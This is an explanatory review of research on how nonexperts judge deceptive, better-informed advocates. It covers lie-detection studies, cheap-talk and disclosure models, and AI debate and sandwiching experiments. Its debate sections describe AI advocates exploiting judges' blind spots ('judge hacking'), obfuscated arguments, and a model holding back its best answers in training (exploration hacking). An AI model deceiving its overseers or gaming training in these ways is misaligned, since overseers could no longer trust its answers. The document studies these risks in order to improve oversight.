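# Evidence on whether nonexperts can detect deception by more knowledgeable advocates

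## The question and how accuracy is measured

People often have to decide whom to believe about things they do not understand. Jurors hear medical experts contradict each other, and people who supervise AI systems rate answers they could not have produced. Psychologists, economists, legal scholars and computer scientists have studied how often nonexperts identify the truthful side when the people or systems arguing know far more and may be lying.

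A judge, meaning the less-informed person who must decide, might be a non-programmer asked what a short piece of code returns when given the numbers 8 and 3. The code divides 8 by 3 and writes down the remainder, then subtracts 3 from 8 and repeats the process, putting each new remainder to the left of the earlier ones, until the number is no longer above zero. One expert says the result is 22, and another says 222. The second expert is right, because the number goes from 8 to 5 to 2, each of these leaves a remainder of 2, and the next subtraction takes it below zero. But the judge can't read the code, and both experts sound confident. The function comes from *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, a write-up by New York University researchers who gave such puzzles to real non-programmers.

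### What the judge is up against

The answer 22 is plausible. The textbook code for writing a number in base 3 is nearly identical to this code, except that it divides where this code subtracts, and 8 in base 3 is 22. So the expert who says 22 might be doing any of several things.

She might know that the answer is 222 and say otherwise. That is a lie under the most widely accepted definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives as a statement the speaker believes to be false, made so that someone else will believe it. Or she might say only true things, such as that 8 in base 3 is 22 and that this code collects remainders just as the standard routine does, without mentioning the subtraction. Philosophers call a true statement meant to mislead a "palter", and it is not a lie under the same definition. Or she might believe everything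 she says because she only glanced at the code and mistook it for the standard routine.

Even if liars do act nervous, looking for nervousness won't identify an expert who is sincerely wrong. Checking each of an expert's statements will expose a lie or an error, but not a palter, which misleads through true statements and can be detected only by someone who knows what the expert left out. Studies also measure accuracy differently. In lie-detection experiments, judges are usually scored on whether they can tell if the speaker believed her own words, while in AI debate experiments they are scored on whether they picked the right answer. A judge who finds the mistaken expert sincere, and so answers 22, is right by the first measure and wrong by the second.

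Judges can also differ in whether they lack skill or information. In the code example, the judge can see all the code but cannot understand it, which is a skill gap. In an information gap, the advocates (the better-informed people or AI systems arguing for an answer) have seen facts or a text that the judge has not. Much of the AI research uses an information gap as a stand-in for a skill gap, an idea that goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted to study systems more capable than people, but the systems of the time were mostly weaker, so they proposed giving the advocates a source the judge could not see: "we replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'".

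Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created the knowledge gap with science fiction stories that the advocates had read and the judge had not. The advocates could reveal short excerpts, which the software marked as verbatim. The researchers say it is unclear how their results would carry over to gaps in reasoning or persuasion. Code is one case where they might not. An excerpt from a story is in plain English and may settle the question once an advocate quotes it, but a non-programmer can already see the decisive line of code and may not understand it. According to the New York University write-up, a dishonest advocate could also, in principle, invent a false but consistent account of how the programming language works. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had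 a strong model argue about science and technology before nonexperts and less capable models, without hiding any text. This is closer to the real problem, but the size of the knowledge gap is harder to control or even measure.

Studies also differ in how many advocates the judge hears. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one, and a coin flip decides whether that advocate argues for the true or the false answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the comparison for debate, and most later AI studies have kept it. The coin flip makes the two conditions comparable, since a judge who guesses will be right about half the time in both, but it also makes the advocate far less reliable than many real advisers. Someone whose adviser is right nine times in ten can do well by always believing them.

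Debate also differs from consultancy in that the judge hears both sides and the two sides answer each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) separates these two differences with a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments that two experts wrote independently. If judges are more accurate with debate than with double consultancy, the exchange between the experts improves accuracy.

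### Scoring a judge

Percent correct is the obvious score, but it means little unless compared with the score for guessing, which is 50 percent with two possible answers and 25 percent with four. Even then, it can mislead, because it depends on how many of the statements are lies. A judge who believes everyone scores 50 percent when half the statements are lies and 80 percent when only a fifth are, though he is no better at telling truth from lies. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) warn lie-detection researchers about this problem in *Deceptively simple*, because most people lean towards belief (the "truth bias"). They recommend signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity, or how well a judge distinguishes true statements from false ones, separately from bias, the general lean towards belief or disbelief.

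The calculation needs two proportions. Call H the share of lies that the judge labels as lies, and F the share of truths that the judge wrongly labels as lies. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, a study in which older and younger adults judged 12 videos, gives the usual formulas:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that one half becomes zero and smaller proportions become negative. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell lies from truths, and a positive c means a lean towards belief. The judge who believes everyone has H = F = 0. Since z has no finite value at zero, that study substitutes 0.01, which gives this judge a d′ of 0 and a c of about 2.3.

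Now suppose another judge catches 20 of 100 lies and wrongly rejects 10 of 100 truths. After a stern warning about liars, she catches 50 lies and rejects 33 truths. She seems much better at detecting lies, but her d′ is 0.44 both times because only her bias has changed. This is general skepticism, in which a judge trusts everyone less but is no better at telling lies from truths. Some AI studies, among them *When does debate help a weak judge*, use a simpler measure called Youden's J, which is H − F. By that measure she improved from 0.10 to 0.17, so small differences can depend on the choice of statistic.

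Real training can have the same weakness. *Re-examining the bad news game* used true and fake Indian headlines to test an online game meant to teach people to spot fake news. Players were no better at telling the true headlines from the fake ones afterwards. When the headlines were shown in one of the two orders tested, players became more inclined to disbelieve them, though the statistical evidence for this shift was inconclusive.

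AI judges have biases as well. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had believed the lone consultant about 90 percent of the time. A judge who did this regardless of the truth would score about 90 percent with honest consultants, 10 percent with dishonest ones and 50 percent overall, so it helps to report accuracy separately for the two kinds.

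Another measure is calibration, the match between a judge's confidence and how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80 percent confidence is right about 80 percent of the time. Researchers usually group judgments by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. To encourage honest reporting, Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, an even split scores −1 and putting 99 percent on the wrong answer scores about −6.6, so a judge who overstates her confidence risks a much lower score. Calibration matters because a judge who knows when she is unlikely to be right can ask for help or decline to decide.

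These numbers show what the advocates contributed only when compared with how the judge would have done without them. Sixty percent accuracy after a debate is a gain if judges would have scored 45 percent alone, but a loss if they would have scored 70. Using fictional stories nearly solves this problem because judges start with little idea of the answer. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges began with between 45 and 55 percent confidence in 91 percent of debates. Khan and colleagues instead included "naive" judges, who answered without expert help, as a baseline, and judges who could read the text, to show the best score one could expect. Carro and colleagues asked each person for an answer before and after the arguments, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. This design also shows whether people abandon correct answers because of the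 arguments, which a single average can conceal.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgments. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Michael and colleagues point out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this process trains models merely to sound truthful. A juror who falls for a bad argument gets one verdict wrong, but training can find and reinforce a weakness that raters share. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when AI systems exploit such weaknesses.

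Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way around this. Two AI systems argue, a person picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, the best way to win is to be honest and training should push both systems towards honesty, but if not, the same training makes them better at lying. Irving and colleagues proved that an idealised version of debate can settle questions far harder than the judge could answer alone, but they said that whether the assumption holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

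The case for it is that a lie has to fit with everything around it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people see a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who cannot see it. The honest player points to the cat's green eye. The liar calls it a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green just above or below. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie in this game, though they had only played it informally. Something similar could happen with the code. The expert defending 22 must say that the process stops after two remainders, and her opponent can ask what number is left at that point. A judge who doesn't know programming can still see that the answer, 2, is above zero.

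But this depends on the judge accepting the opponent's account of what the code does. Irving and colleagues recognized that debate needs some evidence that cannot itself be a lie, since nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden. They also worried that judges might stick to what they already believed or fail to follow the argument. For evidence from outside computing, they pointed to courts, where experts have long explained technical matters to jurors with no background in them. They noted that knowing when this leads jurors to the truth would help in designing AI debates.

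### Testing oversight with people who know less

Researchers cannot check whether people oversee a system correctly on questions that nobody can answer. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) suggests a substitute called "sandwiching", in which researchers pick a task where the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality results from the model. In one example, people who cannot code try to match the judgments of expert software engineers.

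Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the rules in more detail. The nonexperts may use any method they like but get no help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. The researchers hope to find methods reliable enough that expert grading eventually becomes unnecessary. Their first test was simpler. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions by chatting with a model that often made mistakes, and another 100 without it. Some questions came from specialised exams, and the others were about stories of about 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to consult.

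| Results from Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions: percent correct (calibration error) | Timed reading: percent correct (calibration error) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 (6) | 48.6 (17) |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 (16) | 66.9 (17) |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 (12) | 76.8 (7) |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants using the model did better than the model alone and better than they did without it. Their calibration improved on the stories but got worse on the exam questions, where their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent. One plausible reason is that participants could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, but had no similar way to check a claim about, say, medicine.

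The test had only four participants per task, after the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well alone. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real overseers would not. Most importantly, nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. Its false statements were closer to mistakes than to lies, so the result does not show how well the same people would do against an advocate trying to fool them.

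Sandwiching is still used. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), nonexpert users describe the software they want, a coding model builds it, and experts only evaluate the outcome. This design requires experts who know the right answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes research questions that may not meet this requirement, such as how much evidence a given experiment provides about whether an AI system is secretly working against its overseers. Even if such a question is broken into smaller ones, experts may still disagree on some of them, which would leave no agreed answer for grading the nonexperts.

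## What theory predicts when informed advocates compete

Economists were modelling biased advisers decades before anyone proposed AI debate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of their models into two groups. In cheap talk models, the adviser can say anything without direct penalty and the judge cannot check it. In verifiable disclosure models, the adviser can withhold information but cannot misreport it. Most real advisers fall somewhere in between, since they can lie but may lose money or their reputation by doing so. The two extremes lead to nearly opposite conclusions about whether a second adviser helps the judge.

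### When talk is free

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a biased adviser can credibly convey through cheap talk. They found that the adviser effectively reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The textbook version of their model shows why. Suppose a roofer knows what share of a roof needs replacing. The homeowner, who is the judge here, thinks every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely and wants to replace exactly what is needed. The roofer wants her to replace ten percentage points more than needed.

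If she took his figures at face value, he would add ten points to each. She would expect this and subtract ten, so he would add twenty, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But he can still tell her truthfully whether the share is below or above 30 percent. Her best guess is then the middle of the range he names, so she replaces 15 percent if he says "below" and 65 percent if he says "above". When the true share is exactly 30 percent, he would like her to replace 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which she chooses. With any smaller share he prefers 15 percent and with any larger one he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie about the range. The more biased he is, the less he can convey. Once he wants 25 points more than necessary, she can't trust even this rough message and may as well ignore him.

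Advocates in a debate are more biased than the roofer, because each wants the judge to pick the answer she was assigned, even if it is wrong. In the code puzzle, the expert assigned to defend 22 will say "22" regardless of what the code does. Adding a second expert who always says "222" doesn't help, because the judge would hear the same two claims whichever answer is correct.

*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) studies a slightly more hopeful case, in which one expert gains when the judge answers correctly and the other gains when she answers wrongly. The judge doesn't know which expert is which. If the first tells the truth and the second contradicts him, she can't tell whom to believe. Under standard cheap-talk reasoning, she should ignore both and rely on what she already knows. But people in the experiments did not ignore the experts, and they did better than people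 who answered alone, so the prediction is at best incomplete.

### When advocates can hide facts but not invent them

Competition works much better if the judge can trust whatever the advocates show her. Suppose a factory and its neighbour dispute who should pay for a $100,000 clean-up. A laboratory has tested ten soil samples and found the factory's solvent in three. The judge will charge the factory in proportion to the share of contaminated samples, so the right charge is $30,000. Each side has an expert who holds all ten laboratory reports and may show the judge any of them, but nobody can forge a report because the laboratory has signed each one.

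A credulous judge who hears only the factory's expert will see seven clean reports and charge the factory nothing. If she hears only the neighbour's expert, she will see three reports of contamination and charge the full $100,000. If she hears both, she will see all ten reports and charge $30,000. This works even if she suspects neither expert, because whenever her figure is too low or too high, the expert for the side it hurts has another report that will move it in that side's favour.

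Milgrom and Roberts proved a general version of this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). As Boudreau and McCubbins summarise it, even an unsophisticated judge will make a fully informed decision if the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A sophisticated judge might not need the second expert. If she knows the laboratory tested ten samples, she can assume each missing report is bad for the side that withheld it. The factory's expert then shows all seven clean reports, and the judge counts the other three against the factory.

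Suppose the laboratory doesn't sign its reports. The factory's expert can bring ten reports of clean samples, and the neighbour's expert can bring ten reports of contaminated ones. A judge who simply counts the reports will charge $50,000, whether one sample was really contaminated or nine were. The experts are as well informed and as opposed as before, but the judge learns nothing from them.

The result can also fail when the reports are genuine, because neither expert would mention a test result that made both properties unsellable. An "unsophisticated" judge in this model doesn't think about why an advocate might be hiding something, but she can still read a laboratory report. This matters for AI debate because the story experiments, which use verbatim quotations, come fairly close to the disclosure model, while the code puzzle does not.

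Economists disagree about how much better competition is than the alternatives, even when evidence can be checked. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates for himself. It finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because he can decide which party has to prove what. If a factory would normally keep records of the solvent it uses and neither side produces any, he can hold that against the factory, so he learns something even when the evidence looks inconclusive. But he has to know which party would have had the evidence, and a nonexpert may not know that.

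Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, reached a less favourable conclusion. In their model, gathering evidence is costly. In the adversarial system, each party presents only its most favourable piece of evidence, and the court decides based on the difference between the two. In the inquisitorial system, a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. They found that neither system is always better, since the parties know more but the investigator is unbiased.

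Competition could mislead a judge even when all the evidence is genuine, if one side can afford to gather more of it and choose what to show. Suppose that the true pollution level is 50, that readings scatter evenly between 40 and 60, and that the judge takes the midpoint of what the two sides show her. If each side takes nine readings and shows only the one that most favors its case, she will see about 42 from one and 58 from the other, and her estimate will be right. If the side that wants a low figure can afford only one reading, she will see on average 50 and 58, and her estimate will rise to 54.

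### Goldman's novice and two experts

The judges in these models usually know what the advocates want and what kind of evidence exists. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice with less information can judge between two apparent experts who disagree. The novice knows too little about the subject to evaluate their views directly. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, and the experts' credentials, interests and track records.

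A novice who examines the experts' arguments often can't tell whether the premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. Goldman accepted this for what he called esoteric statements, which only someone with expertise can assess. He replied that the exchange may still provide indirect evidence. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman was cautious about this, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look just as impressive. Debaters can exploit judges in other ways too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided 62 percent of the time with a debater who used a biased argument.

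A novice can count the experts on each side without following the argument, but a hundred people who believe whatever their guru tells them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Goldman argued that another expert's agreement counts as evidence if she is more likely to accept the claim when it is true than when it is false. Suppose she accepts 90 percent of a colleague's true claims and 60 percent of his false ones. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that he is right by 1.5. If she accepts everything he says, her agreement leaves the odds unchanged. So the experts needn't have reached their views entirely independently, but the novice does need some idea of how they reached them.

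Credentials raise a similar difficulty, because a degree or licence means that other experts have certified someone's training or competence, and the novice cannot directly judge those experts. Goldman thought that credentials could still be evidence, for the same reasons and with the same limits as agreement. They help less when both experts have them, as is normal in court.

Goldman argued that if a novice has good evidence of bias in one expert and none in the other, she is justified in preferring the second. He cited research on economic studies of cancer drugs, which found that studies funded by drug companies were about one-eighth as likely to reach unfavourable conclusions as studies with nonprofit funding. However, an expert who is paid to hold a view may still be right, and often both sides are paid. Goldman conceded that a bias shared by a whole profession is much harder for an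 outsider to detect.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's present answer can still judge some past ones, because many claims become easy to check later. She can't follow an astronomer's calculation of a future eclipse, but on the day she can see whether it happens. Similarly, a patient can tell that a treatment worked without understanding why. Once a novice has confirmed that some people are experts, they can help her identify others.

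This is a good reply for eclipses, but it is weaker for questions that never get a public answer. It also assumes that an expert who was honest before will be honest now. An advocate who lies only when nobody will be able to check could build an excellent record first.

Goldman's conclusion was mixed, and AI debate is in some ways a harder case than the one he considered. The two advocates are often copies of one model, as they were in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Copies have the same training, track record and incentive to win, so the judge can't use these to choose between them. The judge must rely almost entirely on the arguments, which Goldman thought were the kind of evidence novices were least able to assess. Computer scientists have tried to avoid this problem by structuring the argument so that the judge has to assess only a tiny part of it.

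### Following one disputed branch

Suppose Alice says that a million numbers add up to a certain total, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to look at only one of the numbers. She asks Alice for the total of each half of the list and checks that the two subtotals add up to Alice's original total. If the original total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals must be wrong too. Bob picks one that he says is wrong, and Alice splits that half again. After 20 splits they have reached a single number, which the judge looks up.

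If Alice lied about the total, Bob can always trace the error to a number that doesn't match the list. If she told the truth, every subtotal is right and he has nothing to attack. The judge has done 20 small additions and looked up one number, without needing to know which of them was honest, but the outcome is as reliable as if she had added up the whole list.

Irving and colleagues used this idea in their proposal for AI debate. A claim rests on other claims, which rest on still others, so the full argument is like a tree with far too many branches to read. In a debate, the advocates follow only the branch they disagree about, until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. Irving and colleagues proved that if both advocates argue optimally, a judge with limited time can settle any question in the class PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer can answer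 with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. A judge who instead read one advocate's written proof could settle only questions in the class NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller.

"Perfect play" is a demanding condition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that Bob must identify which of Alice's smaller claims is flawed, which may take far more computation than Alice used to produce them. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that both advocates can solve any problem in PSPACE, which no real system can.

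### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob can find the wrong subtotal because he can add up the numbers himself. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments in which he has no comparable way to find the error. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a proof of 1,000 steps, one of which has a hidden flaw. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but each step looks fine to him. A judge with time to check 20 steps has a 2 percent chance of picking the flawed one, and she might not notice the flaw even then.

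If the judge accepts every proof in which Bob can't point to an error, she will accept Alice's false proof. But if she rejects a proof whenever Bob insists that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat every sound proof. Barnes and Christiano called arguments like Alice's obfuscated arguments. They are a direct problem for the hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute, because Bob can't refute Alice here even though he is honest, as able as she is, and right about the answer.

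For example, quick tests can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its divisors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob has run the test, so he knows that she is wrong about at least one range. But to say which one, he would have to find a divisor, which he may have no practical way to do. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe this move as breaking an easy question into hard subclaims. They note that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier debate experiments.

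In this example, Bob could show the judge his test. He would have serious difficulty convincing the judge if his knowledge came from long experience or from many small clues that he couldn't set out as an argument of his own.

### Two attempts at a repair

In 2023 the same three researchers proposed "doubly-efficient debate", in which an honest advocate can win with a manageable amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent who can do vastly more. In the original proof, the honest advocate might need to carry out an astronomically long calculation.

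The main requirement is a procedure for answering the question, written out in steps that a person could check. Suppose it has 1,000 steps and Alice cheats at step 617. Bob has carried out the procedure too, so they compare their results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they begin to differ, and so on. They need about ten comparisons to find the first step where they disagree, and the judge checks only that step. Some steps may be human judgments that vary from one occasion to the next, as long as small changes in how people tend to answer don't change the final result.

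This solves the problem of the hidden flaw, because Bob no longer has to search a proof that Alice chose. But someone must be able to write out the whole procedure and carry it out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls this kind of restriction a significant sacrifice, because in the original version advocates needed to spell out only a small fraction of an argument that might be far too long to write in full.

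The 2025 protocol is meant to keep that advantage. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to say which is false. Alice then picks one and argues that his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example of the 1,000-step proof, Bob believes the conclusion is false, so he might give each step a 99.5 percent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole proof then has less than a 1 percent chance of being right. To beat him, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is clearly off. If the flaw is so well hidden that neither of them can tell the flawed step from the others, she has no good estimate to challenge, and Bob has expressed well-founded doubt about the proof without locating the flaw.

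By the same arithmetic, if every step is sound but each of Bob's estimates is off by only half a percentage point, the combined error makes a valid proof fail. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates are slightly wrong. A long chain in which every link must hold is not stable. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists turning unstable arguments into stable ones as an open problem.

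The protocol also requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover, by a certain factor. The results concern advocates who have already learned to play well. UK AISI warns that a model might avoid giving its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking.

Stability is easier to picture when pieces of evidence are added together than when each step depends on the last. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most of 1,000 measurements came out positive, and Alice says that 900 did. At least 400 of those 900 would have to be wrong to change the answer. If that many were wrong, Bob could pick ten of the 900 at random and have a better than 99 percent chance of picking at least one wrong one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* develops a similar idea. Its protocol requires Bob to understand the argument's structure well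 enough to sample the parts that could change the outcome, even if he doesn't know whether Alice's answers to them are correct.

The paper also proves a matching limit, that debates of this type can settle a problem efficiently only if its fractional block sensitivity is low. This quantity roughly measures how many separate groups of answers could each overturn the conclusion. In the 1,000-step proof, every step could overturn it, while the measurements contain only about two separate groups large enough to do so. The limit holds if advocates learn what the judge thinks only by asking her questions. A protocol that used knowledge of how people reach their judgments might do better, but nobody has shown how.

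### Judges with shared blind spots

All these debates end with a human judge answering a small question, and their guarantees depend on her getting it right often enough. If her errors are random, asking her again or asking someone else will usually correct them. Asking her again won't correct a systematic error, because she will make the same mistake every time. Voudouris (2026) argued in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debate is vulnerable to systematic errors because advocates can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

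A low error rate gives judges little protection against a dishonest advocate. If people are wrong about only 1 percent of ordinary questions, they will still give the wrong answer to 10,000 out of a million, and a dishonest advocate might need to steer the debate to just one of those. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes this point by separating the questions people normally receive from those that trained advocates would lead them to. The two sets could differ so much that judges are right 99 percent of the time on the first and nearly always wrong on the second.

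The post also suggests a partial remedy. Suppose we trust the human judge's answers on all but a small fraction of questions, but we don't know which ones are bad. Bob may then overrule the judge on up to that fraction of questions, and Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of mistakes of that size. To stop Bob from overruling whichever answers suit him, the judge can ask a copy of him, saved before the debate began, which answers it would reject in a random sample of questions.

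A reader of the post raised the serious objection that the questions relevant to any particular dispute may be a tiny fraction of all questions. Bob could then use his whole allowance on them and defeat Alice even when she is right.

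## Laboratory studies of lie detection

Cheap-talk models assume that a lie looks and sounds like the truth. If lies looked or sounded different, a judge could learn something even from two experts whose claims she can't check. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1940s, nearly always in the same way. Some volunteers, usually students, tell the truth or lie about their opinions or about something they have seen or done. Other volunteers, who have never met them, watch or hear the statements and say whether each is a lie. They have no lie detector, no special training and no way to look anything up. Usually half of the statements are lies, so a judge who guesses will be right about half the time.

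### Slightly better than guessing

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements of just under a minute each. On average, judges were right 54 percent of the time, recognising 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies. One group of judges averaged 73 percent and another 31 percent, but scores far from the average came mostly from studies with few judgments.

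The formulas from the first section give the judges' sensitivity and bias. H is 0.47, and F is 0.39 because judges took 39 percent of the truths for lies:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20
- bias: c = −½ (−0.08 − 0.28) = 0.18

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 groups of judges and got an average of 0.24. A judge with that sensitivity who heard one lie and one truth would correctly identify which was which about 57 percent of the time. Judging a debate involves the same kind of choice, so she might do roughly this well if she went only by how honest each advocate seemed.

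Accusations are even less reliable when lies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, a judge performing at the average rates will catch about 24 of them but also mistake about 370 of the 950 truths for lies. Only 6 percent of her accusations will be right, compared with 5 percent if she picked statements at random. She might accuse people less often if she knew that lies were rare, but this would help very little. With a d′ of 0.24, a judge cautious enough to mistake only 5 percent of truths for lies would catch just 8 percent of lies, and about 8 percent of her accusations would be right.

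The proportion of lies also affects the overall score. At Bond and DePaulo's average rates, a judge would score 60 percent if one statement in twenty were a lie and 48 percent if nineteen in twenty were. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied this proportion in three experiments and found the linear relationship that this arithmetic predicts. It held whether judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they already knew the speaker. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data, focusing on the even split between truths and lies that nearly all experiments use.

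Some researchers think people detect deception better in a live conversation than these experiments suggest. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to one of them, argues that the data repeatedly show otherwise. Bond and DePaulo's comparison supports the reply. In studies that tested both groups, people who talked with the speaker were not significantly better at telling lies from truths than people who only watched, but they were more inclined to believe the speaker.

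### Wrong signs or weak signs

Judges might do badly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars show few signs. People around the world say that liars avoid eye contact, but liars mostly don't, so the first explanation seems plausible. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* They pooled studies that had measured how speakers behaved and whom the judges disbelieved, rather than asking judges what they looked for. They then compared the results with an earlier meta-analysis of how liars really behave. The table gives some of the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and a negative number means that the behavior goes with honesty.

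| Sign | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Account seems inconsistent or ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Account is plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Voice sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Account is detailed | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Looks away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Eye contact influenced judges much less than people's stated beliefs would suggest. Judges were influenced most by how competent the speaker seemed, which had almost no relationship with lying in the three small studies that measured it. This is worrying for anyone who has to judge experts, since an expert who is lying will usually still seem competent.

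In general, though, judges' instincts pointed the right way. Across 57 signs, the ones that made judges suspicious tended to be the ones that went with lying (a correlation of 0.59). Hartwig and Bond then broke accuracy down into three factors, measuring it as the correlation between lying and being judged a liar:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first factor, 0.36, is how well a statistical formula can predict lying from the speaker's behaviour. In research on other kinds of human judgment, this factor averages 0.80. The second is how well a similar formula can predict the judges' verdicts, which is harder if the judges use the signs inconsistently. The third is how closely the two formulas agree. If judges gave every sign exactly the right weight, the third factor would rise to 1, but accuracy would only rise from 0.21 to 0.23. Accuracy would double if the signs were twice as informative.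 It is therefore low mainly because liars and honest people behave so similarly.

The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it by division, assuming that what one formula missed was unrelated to what the other missed. When they replaced that assumption with figures from other fields, they got values between 0.73 and 0.86. These lower values leave judges more room to improve, but weak signs of deception are still the biggest obstacle.

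The communication researcher Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, argued that the strength of the signs of lying varies from study to study. A 1981 meta-analysis found that people's voices were 2.26 standard deviations higher when they lied, but by 2003 the estimate had fallen to 0.21. Within a single study, a formula that combines several signs typically classifies about 68 percent of statements correctly, but the signs that work in one study often fail in the next. Levine attributes this to overfitting, in which a formula picks up the quirks of the speakers whose statements were used to build it. Researchers usually test the formula on those same statements.

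Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, tested whether people who know more about the verbal signs of lying are better at judging whether an account is true. They asked 246 people how 17 features of a person's account, such as contradictions or descriptions of places, relate to lying. On average, participants' answers agreed with the research on five or six features. Each participant then judged eight accounts of upsetting experiences, half of them invented. Those who knew more gave true accounts slightly higher credibility ratings but were no better at spotting the invented ones.

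It also made no significant difference whether participants watched a video, listened to a recording or read a transcript. Bond and DePaulo had found much the same, except that judges did worse with silent video, with only 50.5 percent accuracy. People who judge written AI debates therefore probably lose little by not seeing or hearing an advocate.

### Believing by default

Levine proposes truth-default theory to explain why judges believe too much. He argues that we normally believe what people tell us, and that the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to us unless something triggers suspicion. He thinks this is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would be impossible if we doubted everything.

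If the theory is right, the experiments may overestimate how often people notice lies, because asking "Is this a lie?" gives them a reason to be suspicious. According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, people catch almost no lies as they hear them when nobody raises the question. Unnoticed lies seem more of a danger in consultancy than in debate, where two advocates who contradict each other give the judge an obvious reason to doubt at least one of them. A judge who hears only one consultant may never wonder whether the consultant is lying.

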